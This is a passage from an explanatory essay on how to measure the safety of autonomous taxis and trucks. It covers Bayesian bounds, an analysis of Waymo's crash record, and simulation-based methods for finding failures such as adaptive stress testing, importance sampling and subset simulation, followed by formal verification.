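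Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a full prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anybody has an opinion that detailed. The conservative method needs much less, for example a probability $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some very low value $\varepsilon$. Many prior distributions are consistent with that probability, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

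Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the worst case is a prior that puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. The good taxi is then as bad as the engineers' belief allows, and the bad taxi is as hard as possible to tell from a good one. Bayes' theorem gives a final confidence of at least

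$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Take $p$ as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ as a tenth of that.

| Prior probability that the taxi is at least ten times safer than the limit | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence therefore saves a lot of driving, but the testing still required can be impractical. For the aviation target, a 90% prior belief in a rate of $10^{-10}$ reduces the failure-free operation required from 3 billion hours to about 830 million.

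The prior evidence must also show that the taxi's failure rate is clearly below the limit. If the engineers are 90% sure only that the taxi meets the limit, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however far it drives. This is partly a mathematical technicality, because the worst case is a choice between a failure rate exactly at the limit and one imperceptibly above it, but it also reflects the fact that driving cannot distinguish two nearly equal rates.

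A single death can cause a worse problem, because the 90% might consist entirely of imaginary taxis that never kill anybody, and one death would rule out all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a minimum death rate that no real car could go below.

The weak point is the source of the 90%, which is a judgment. It has to rest on evidence other than the road miles, or the miles are counted twice. Simulation can supply some of that evidence by speeding up the search for rare failures, but somebody has to judge how closely the simulator matches real driving.

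### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who is at fault, with those human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55. This means Waymo had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. One of the 3 was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco.

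The table below gives the counts implied by Waymo's percentages. Its exact Poisson intervals treat the human figures as certain, so they are slightly too narrow. The human figure for fatal crashes comes from an independent study, discussed below.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
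| Any airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Death | 2 | about 6 | 67% fewer | 96% fewer to 21% more |

Luck doesn't plausibly explain a difference this large in injuries, including serious ones. The serious-injury count may still rise a little. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo waits for police reports before it adds such crashes, and its Phoenix count apparently doesn't include this one. With 4 serious-injury crashes, the reduction would be 93% (interval 82–98%).

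Waymo's figures for December 2025 also work out at 3 serious crashes, in 170.7 million miles, so its taxis had none in the next 100 million. This is only weak evidence that they have improved, because at the earlier rate they would have had just 1.8 more on average, and the chance of none was about one in six.

The rule of three helps interpret the 100% reductions in serious crashes that Waymo lists for three cities. Los Angeles had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.04 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, the bound is 0.14, only slightly below the human rate of 0.17. Atlanta had only 8.6 million miles, so its bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so Atlanta's 100% reduction is very weak evidence that the taxis are safer.

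Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving a Waymo by late August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025 (on the 19th, according to the tracker site Humanoid Liability), a driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in stationary traffic. In Arizona that September, a Waymo had slowed to enter a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. In Dallas in August 2026, after the period in the table, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

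With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is $6.30/n$, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. The human rate on comparable streets is about 2.2. So the record doesn't quite show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, although that is the most likely explanation. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. After the Dallas crash, it would need about 350 million miles, which it might reach around the end of 2026 if nobody else dies.

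Counting only fatal crashes that the taxis caused gives zero, with an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then have to leave out blameless drivers too. If that halved the human rate to 1.1, it would equal the taxis' upper bound.

### Whose driving to compare it with

Waymo chose its own benchmark, so independent checks are valuable. For *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports Waymo had to file with the federal regulator for 2021–2024. Companies must report even tiny bumps that human drivers don't report, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and at least two of the three had to agree.

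After exclusions, 64 crashes remained in 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, which is 68% lower (interval 60–75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. There were no fatal crashes, but only about one would have been expected at the human rate.

The human benchmark for crashes causing any injury includes an upward correction because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

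Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers, because nobody can be hurt inside a taxi that is driving to its next passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the crashed Waymos were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at driverless crashes from every company that files reports and found that about 28% caused an injury, against 66% of human crashes. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion when every car had people in it, there would be about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72% fewer than human drivers would have. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and airbag crashes are down by just as much as injuries.

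The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with them shows whether the taxis make the streets safer than they are now, but a sober and attentive driver would be a harder test. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated properly. This probably doesn't matter for serious injuries. Waymo's three crashes would be significantly fewer than careful drivers' as long as those drivers would have had more than about 8, and the average driver would have had 58. It could matter a great deal for deaths, because that comparison is already close.

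The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo contributes to without touching anything. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto US 101 by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later an SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison would not count this crash, because it includes only those in which its car makes contact with something, to match police data on human drivers. Matching the data is fair to a point, but it makes a car whose typical mistake is to stop in a bad place look safer than it is. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that the taxis' mistakes were nearly always overcautious ones like this. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another driver had hit a Waymo from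 behind.

### New roads, new cities and new software

Waymo's benchmark covers ordinary streets but not freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that similar incidents happened in May and that Waymo has stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

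No one could have predicted from the taxis' good record on city streets that they would drive into freeway construction zones. Counting freeway crashes might not have revealed the problem either, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. Measuring this risk requires counting how many construction zones the taxis met and how many they drove into.

New cities raise the same question in a milder form. Human drivers average 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. If its experience elsewhere didn't count, a fleet entering a new city would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer there than the average human driver, and about 136 million without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. In practice, people assume that experience in Phoenix is evidence about safety in Denver. It surely is, but it's hard to say how strong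 that evidence is.

Insurers have to estimate crash risk to price liability. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, combined each city's own crash rate with an estimate based on the other cities. The weight on a city's own record is roughly $N\tau^2/(N\tau^2+1)$, where $N$ is its number of crashes and $\tau$ measures how much cities differ. With 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the other cities, even where the taxis had driven for years. The estimate for a city with no record comes entirely from other cities.

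Software updates are the most awkward objection, because they change the system whose failures are being counted. The same paper treats every release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few for statistical analysis. It also notes that recent miles make up a large share of the total, and about 37% of the total does date from the first half of 2026. But the latest release may have only a few weeks of driving behind it.

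Suppose Waymo issued a new release every month and restarted the mile count each time. At 17 million miles a month, a release with no serious crashes would have an upper bound of 0.18 per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.21. Even with no serious crashes, then, each release would have barely enough miles to show a lower rate of serious injuries than human drivers, and far too few to show a lower rate of deaths.

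Starting again from zero after an update is too strict, since most of the system stays the same. If people are 95% confident that the old version meets a limit, and 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe, they can be at least 94% confident that the new one meets the limit too, because the two chances of being wrong, 5% and 1%, add up to 6%. After twenty such updates with no new evidence from the road, the guaranteed confidence falls to 75%. To keep it above 90% over twenty updates, the engineers would need to be about 99.75% sure each time that the new version was at least as safe.

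## Searching for failures in simulation

Next month's software has not yet driven on the road, so road data alone cannot make anyone 99.75% sure that it is at least as safe as this month's. Most of that confidence has to come from simulation. A simulator can test a new release overnight without endangering anybody, but ordinary simulated traffic is about as uneventful as real traffic, and a good self-driving taxi hardly ever crashes in it. Engineers therefore steer the simulator towards situations where a crash is more likely.

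How testers steer a search for failures depends on what they want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three questions: whether any failure exists, which failure is the most likely, and how probable failure is overall. A programmer looking for bugs can use any failure. Someone deciding what to repair first needs the likely ones, and someone deciding whether to release the software needs the overall probability.

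A single method can sometimes answer all three questions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes one that estimates the overall probability of failure, finds individual failures in the process, and can then identify the most likely one. More often, engineers choose a method for one question, and its output doesn't answer the others well. For example, if a search makes a taxi crash in nine out of ten runs, that isn't evidence of how often the taxi would crash in traffic.

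All of these methods vary the disturbances, which are things outside the software's control, such as how hard a bus brakes, how slippery the road is or how wrong a sensor reading is. Let $x$ be the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, and $p(x)$ its probability in real traffic. The methods treat the taxi's software as a black box, feeding in $x$ and recording what happens.

### Pushing down the safety margin

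Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system break its specification. Trying disturbances at random could take too long, so the search uses a safety margin to measure how close the system comes to failing. This number is positive when the system meets the specification and negative when it doesn't. The search then looks for disturbances that minimise the margin.

For the taxi approaching a stopped bus 25 metres ahead at 13.4 metres a second, a natural margin is the gap left when the taxi stops. If the brakes respond after $d$ seconds and then slow the taxi at a rate of $a$, the margin in metres is

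$$m = 25 - 13.4\,d - \frac{13.4^2}{2a}.$$

With no delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the margin is 10 metres. A falsification algorithm might try a delay of half a second and keep it because it cuts the margin to 3.3 metres. Reducing the braking to 5 then cuts the margin to 0.3 metres, and reducing the braking to 4.5 makes the margin −1.7 metres, which means a crash. The algorithm needed only three changes because it used the margin after each one to choose the next.

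Nobody has a formula for $m$ in a real simulator, but the software can still measure the margin after each run. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time, and a program then calculates the margin. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. At any moment the margin is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the margin for the whole flight is the smallest value this reaches.

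This example also shows how a margin can steer a search badly. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, the margin is 2,500. Bringing them to the same altitude makes a collision much easier to reach but doesn't change the margin, so the search doesn't count the change as progress. Rescaling the two distances helps if engineers know their typical ranges.

A falsification algorithm also searches for failures without regard to how plausible they are. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the taxi's lane too late for any software to avoid a crash. Falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

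### Learning the likeliest way to fail

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set this up as a game for a reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error. The program controls the disturbances. At each moment $t$ it picks a disturbance $x_t$, given the state $s_t$, and receives a reward:

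$$
R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}
$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. The miss distance guides the program towards a failure, much as the margin does in falsification. The logarithms favour plausible failures, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total.

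Suppose a taxi takes ten distance readings, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 metre, and it crashes if the errors add up to 10 metres. One reading could be wrong by 10 metres and the others perfect, which lowers the log-probability by 50 compared with having no errors. Or each could be wrong by 1 metre, which lowers it by only 5. The program therefore learns to produce a small, steady error, and engineers learn to worry about that more than one wild reading.

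Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The software was a compiled file whose internal state they could not see, so they searched by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, and found near-collisions in 18.

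Several of these happened because the simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one case the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so a pilot whom the system had told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its instruction too late. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the team developing ACAS X.

The search deliberately looked for the worst plausible outcome in each encounter, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Without an adversary, a later version had near-collisions in about 0.017% of nearly 6 million encounters from the same model.

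Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the program for making one fail but not the other. This suits software updates because it searches directly for situations in which the new release is worse than the old one.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

To get a probability out of a biased search, engineers have to undo the bias. Importance sampling does this by drawing disturbances from an artificial distribution, $q(x)$, in which dangerous events are common, and giving each run a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. If $F(x)$ is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that doesn't, the estimate from $n$ runs is

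$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a bus ahead brakes hard on one approach in 10,000, and the taxi hits it a tenth of those times. The true crash probability is $10^{-5}$ per approach. In the simulator, engineers make the bus brake hard in half the runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 involve hard braking and 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000 = 10^{-5}$, which matches the true probability. The estimate's typical error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million runs to get the error that low.

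The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose the taxi also crashes on another one in 100,000 approaches for a reason unrelated to hard braking, which doubles the true probability of a crash. The 1,000 runs would include only about 0.01 crashes of this second kind on average, so the engineers would almost certainly miss it, get $10^{-5}$ again, and still calculate an error of 14%. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average over endless repetitions is right, but a single study can still miss half the risk if $q$ gives too little probability to one way of failing.

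Long runs create another difficulty because the weights multiply. If engineers double the probability of some action at each of 20 steps, a run that contains all 20 actions has a weight of about one in a million. The usual remedy is to interfere as little as possible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the behaviour of only one surrounding vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. For each manoeuvre a vehicle could make, they multiply the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash, then add up the results for that vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total drives more aggressively, and the others drive normally.

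This approach grew out of work that Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. To address the curse of rarity, they trained the surrounding vehicles with dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. They tried the method with a real car in virtual traffic on test tracks and reported that it made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

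The newer study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town in Michigan. The system crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers. The laps also exposed a bug that nobody had been looking for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the bug.

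This crash rate was easy to measure, though. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a 10% error, in about 33,000 miles. The real test of importance sampling is a car as good as a human driver, for which ordinary simulation would need 33 million miles.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Take a failure with a probability of $10^{-5}$ per run. Ordinary sampling with $N$ runs has a relative error of

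$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{PN}},$$

so an error of 10% needs about 10 million runs, of which 100 fail. At one second each, they would take 116 days on one computer.

In subset simulation, engineers might start with 20,000 ordinary runs and keep the 2,000 with the smallest safety margins. If the taxi came within 6 metres of the bus in those runs and no others, the probability of coming that close is about 0.1.

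Next they build the number back up to 20,000 by making small random changes to the disturbances in the surviving runs. They accept changes according to how likely the new disturbances are in reality, and reject any that bring the gap back above 6 metres. Now every run is a fairly close call. They again keep the closest tenth, which might all be within 4 metres, and carry on in the same way. If a tenth of the runs in the fifth group end in a crash, the overall probability is

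$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}.$$

This takes about 100,000 runs, a hundredth of the number needed for ordinary sampling. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same comparison. At one second per run, the 100,000 runs take little more than a day.

Part of that budget pays for the fact that the runs are correlated. A new run made by slightly changing an old one resembles it, so it adds less information than a fresh one would. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give an approximate formula for the relative variance if the runs at each level were independent. With $M$ runs per level, a conditional probability of $p_k$ at level $k$ and five levels of 0.1, it is

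$$\sum_{k}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k M} = \frac{5 \times 0.9}{0.1\,M} = \frac{45}{M}.$$

A 10% error would then require 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total. If it actually takes 100,000, correlation has multiplied the number of runs needed by about four and a half. Correlation also makes the error hard to calculate from a single study. The safest check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from scratch and see how much the answers vary.

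López and Azarbahram use a neater way to make new runs when the simulator can pause and restart. They save the simulator's state whenever a run reaches the next level, copy it, and let each copy continue with fresh randomness. This reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it, because the copies have the same history up to the point where the state was saved.

A bad choice of margin is harder to fix. If engineers rank runs by the gap between the taxi and the bus, they will discard a run in which the taxi stops well short of the bus but a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. By the fifth level, they may have none of these runs left. Wang and colleagues used subset simulation to estimate the probability of misreading handwritten digits, which they could check by brute force. The method systematically overestimated the failure probability with a conventional margin, and its error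 was 400 to 500 times smaller with a measure learned from examples of failures.

### Failures in a commercial truck

Until 2026, researchers had demonstrated these searches on self-driving vehicles almost entirely with simple academic software, which fails fairly easily. In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by Warner, Eddy and colleagues, reported a test on the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work and employs three of its authors.

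They compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, a method that tries to find the whole range of likely failures instead of a single one. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, as many image generators do. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The method runs the simulator with ordinary disturbances, records the safety margins, and trains the model to generate disturbances that produce a requested margin. It then requests smaller margins, simulates the disturbances the model generates, and retrains the model on the most dangerous ones, typically the worst 30% or 50%. This repeats until the requested margin reaches failure.

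Delecki and colleagues measured how much of the true range of failures each method covered. In a simulated F-16 fighter with software that pulls it out of dives, the diffusion model generated close matches for 98% of the known failures, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. For a simulated lunar lander, the figures were 88% and 3%. To know the true range, they had to find 1,000 failures by ordinary sampling, which for the lander took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Nobody could do that for a commercial truck, so the coverage there is unknown.

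In the truck test, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the disturbances are random errors in the truck's measurements of the car's position.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing, after 1,000 training runs | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
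| Diffusion-based failure sampling, after 1,000 training runs | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, while a simple research model of a driver crashed in 40% of its ordinary runs. Both search methods found collisions in the commercial software. The computing cost per collision was about 2 cents for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for the diffusion model.

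The diffusion model's nine collisions are probably more useful to an engineer than the roughly 280 that adaptive stress testing found. The log-probabilities in the last column differ by 1,379. If the runs were of similar length, this makes a typical collision from adaptive stress testing less likely by a factor with about 600 digits. Its collisions also closely resembled one another, and the errors included pushes in the wrong direction that did nothing to cause the crash. The method is meant to find the most likely failure, but here it converged on one that it could produce reliably.

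Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided those nine crashes. In four, it would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which is more than it can manage. The other five were failures of the planning software. Checking this is good practice, because unavoidable crashes give the programmers little to repair.

### Wrong probabilities and repeated failures

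Any claim that a failure is likely depends on $p(x)$, and people usually have to guess part of it. They often assume that errors at different moments are independent. In the earlier example, ten independent errors of about 1 metre each have about a 0.08% chance of adding up to the 10 metres or more that causes a crash. If a misaligned sensor makes all ten errors the same, the chance of a crash rises to 16%, about 200 times as high, even though each individual reading is just as accurate as before.

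Warner and colleagues treat their error model as an upper limit, so they don't have to measure the sensors. A sensor that stays within the limit should do no worse than the simulation. This works for the size of the errors, but it doesn't cover a sensor whose errors are small and always in the same direction, because the model draws a new error at every step.

Engineers can test a model of disturbances by checking whether it reproduces known data. Liu and colleagues did this for human drivers. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the chances of different mistakes until the crashes resembled those in real data. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Tuning partly explains this agreement, so a match in a town whose crashes weren't used for tuning would be more convincing. Repeating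 the search with other plausible values of $p(x)$ is also wise, because if the ranking of failures changes completely, it shouldn't be used to set priorities.

Experts can catch some of a simulator's mistakes by looking at the failures it produces. In some of the ACAS X near-collisions, the simulated pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction and then obeyed it. Lee and colleagues noted that pilots don't normally do this. During the five-second delay before the pilot obeyed, the simulator had kept using the radar-based model of how pilots fly when they have no instruction.

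Counting collisions can also mislead, since hundreds of them can come from a single fault. Engineers should group similar failures and count the groups. They should also restart the search from different places and reward it for finding something new, although this reward can make the search find failures less often. In one of the tests in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a search with no incentive for variety found failures in 32% of its trials, compared with 24% for the full method. But its failures were much less varied, scoring 0.48 for variety compared with 0.78 for the full method.

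A method designed to find varied failures can still miss a whole group of them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a diffusion model that missed collisions with cars coming from certain directions at a junction because its training data contained too few examples. The remedy was to train a separate model for each kind of encounter, which works only for the kinds that somebody has listed.

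### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search that minimises the margin will also exploit mistakes in the simulator. If simulated tyres lose their grip too suddenly, the search will find many skids that would never happen on a road. Engineers can discover this by replaying the failures on a test track. They also need to replay some of the runs that the system passed, to look for dangers that the simulator missed. If 60 randomly chosen passes all go well on the track, then by the rule of three, at most about 5% of the simulator's passes would fail there, with 95% confidence.

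Some failures cannot occur in a simulator. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all the other vehicles, so their test could not reveal any failure to detect one. They did the same when they drove a real car on the track among virtual vehicles. That test was an improvement because it used the car's real brakes and steering, but it still did not use the cameras.

Real tests are expensive, so it makes sense to choose them carefully. In August 2026, Parashar and colleagues at MIT and the chip company NVIDIA published a method that uses a cheap simulator to decide which tests to run on the real system. After a few initial tests, they train a model to predict how dangerous each scenario will be for the real system. They look for scenarios unlike those already tried, keep the ones in which the system is likely to fail, and sort these into groups. They then test one scenario from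 each group, retrain the model on the results, and repeat the process.

The simulator helps to decide which scenarios are likely to fail. For a group of similar scenarios, let $\hat{y}_r$ be the model's prediction of the real danger and $y_s$ the danger in the simulator. With $n$ scenarios that have both numbers, and $k$ more that have only the simulator's, the estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_r^{\,i} - \beta y_s^{\,i}\right) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_s^{\,j}.$$

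If $\beta$ is 1, this is the simulator's average danger plus a correction for its average error. The method makes $\beta$ smaller when the correlation $\rho$ between the two numbers is weaker, and it ignores the simulator when $\beta$ is 0. With plenty of simulator runs, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 but only 2% for a correlation of 0.15.

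The experiments support this. On a set of street images paired with computer-generated copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the chosen tests exposed a failure, compared with 14% to 17% without the simulator data. On a driving task with a correlation of about 0.15, the method found slightly more failures without the simulator data.

Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as random testing and other search methods, but the gain was smaller on the driving task, where 32% of their tests exposed a failure, compared with 21–23% of tests chosen at random. The "real" system in that task was itself a closed-loop simulator, and its substitute was open-loop playback, which takes less compute.

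Only one of the four tasks used a physical machine, a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. With ten random tests and 20 chosen ones, the new method exposed failures in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% for a rival method, and found severe failures that the rival missed. However, the robot walked in a pen made of cardboard boxes, and it often failed because it came close to a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. That may be sensible behaviour. Real tests can therefore have artefacts too, and someone has to check whether each failure would matter in service.

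### When the search finds nothing

The most tempting mistake is to treat an unsuccessful search as proof that no failure is possible. In the 82 encounters where Lee and colleagues found no near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The truck experiment shows how easily a search can miss failures. Before the main test, Warner and colleagues tried different settings for adaptive stress testing. With the default learning rate, which controls how quickly the program changes its behaviour, 96% of runs ended in a collision. At about three times that rate, or a sixth of it, only 3% did, although the truck's software was the same. An engineer who had tried only one of those two rates might have concluded that the truck was very hard to crash.

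The rule of three applies to random samples of the conditions in the claim, so it can't be used on the results of a search, which doesn't sample at random. It does apply to the 2,000 ordinary truck runs, which had no collisions. Under the simulator's assumptions, they give an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate per cut-in. A truck that met 20 such cut-ins a day could have a collision every five weeks and still be consistent with that result.

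Engineers can better judge a search that finds no failures by putting known faults back into the software, such as the one that made Cruise's taxi misjudge the articulated bus, and measuring how many the search detects and how long it takes. If it finds 18 of 20 planted faults within a day, then a day-long search that finds nothing new is fairly good evidence that no similar faults remain, but much weaker evidence about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

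## Proving properties of the parts that can be modelled

A proof can rule out faults that testers never thought to inject, because it covers every case in its model. But nobody can model a whole autonomous taxi on a public street, so engineers prove properties of its parts, such as the logic that switches between modes, its stopping distance, or a small neural network. Even then, as Leahy and colleagues point out, the proof is often about a simplified model of the part.

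### Logic with a finite number of states

*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a controller for a driverless freight train. It selects acceleration, coasting or braking ten times a second. Its modes include driving, waiting for permission to proceed and braking for an obstacle.

Model checking explores every state that a controller like this can reach. The checker starts in the initial state, applies every possible input, adds any new states to a list, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. Suppose the rule is that the train must never accelerate while its obstacle sensor is on. If a state on the list breaks the rule, the checker returns the sequence of inputs that leads there. If none does, the rule holds for journeys of any length.

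The train's position is a real number, so there are infinitely many inputs. Eder and colleagues sort them into classes that the controller treats alike, such as all the positions from which the train would stop more than 200 metres short of its destination. These classes come from the conditions in the controller's design, so they are safer than a tester's guess about which situations are similar. Eder and colleagues then build a set of tests of which any faulty version of the software must fail at least one. This guarantee depends on hypotheses, such as a limit on the number of states in the software, but engineers who have the source code can check them. Aviation's software standard has accepted model checking as evidence since 2011.

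A train with correct logic can still fail to stop in time. From its top speed of 22 metres per second, the train needs 242 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If its sensor detects obstacles only up to 200 metres ahead, the train can follow the rule and still hit one at about 9 metres per second. Ruling out such a collision requires a model of the train's motion.

### Motion

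Reachability analysis calculates an envelope containing every state a moving system could reach, one time step at a time. Suppose a taxi is 24 to 26 metres from a stopped bus, is travelling at 13 to 14 metres a second, and brakes at 5 to 7 metres per second squared. After one second its speed is between 6 and 9 metres a second and the gap is between 12.5 and 16.5 metres. Calculating two more steps shows that the gap never falls below 4.4 metres, so the taxi stops before reaching the bus for every combination of values in those ranges. Real problems have more variables and need special software. The envelope tends to widen at each step because the software rounds it outwards, and the result covers only a stated period.

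A barrier certificate covers all future time, and nobody has to calculate a trajectory. It is a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in every starting state. It must also satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(x) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

wherever $h$ is zero or more, for every disturbance in the model, with $\alpha$ a positive constant. In words, $h$ is a safety margin that may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts safe therefore stays safe.

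For a taxi that can brake at 6 metres per second squared, a suitable margin is $h = g - v^2/12$, where $g$ is the gap to the bus and $v$ is the taxi's speed. This is the distance that would remain if the taxi immediately braked fully to a stop. At 13.4 metres per second and 25 metres from the bus, the margin is 10 metres. Coasting reduces it by 13.4 metres every second, while full braking keeps it constant because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the taxi may coast until the margin is 6.7 metres. It must then start braking, gently at first, and reach full braking by the time the margin is zero.

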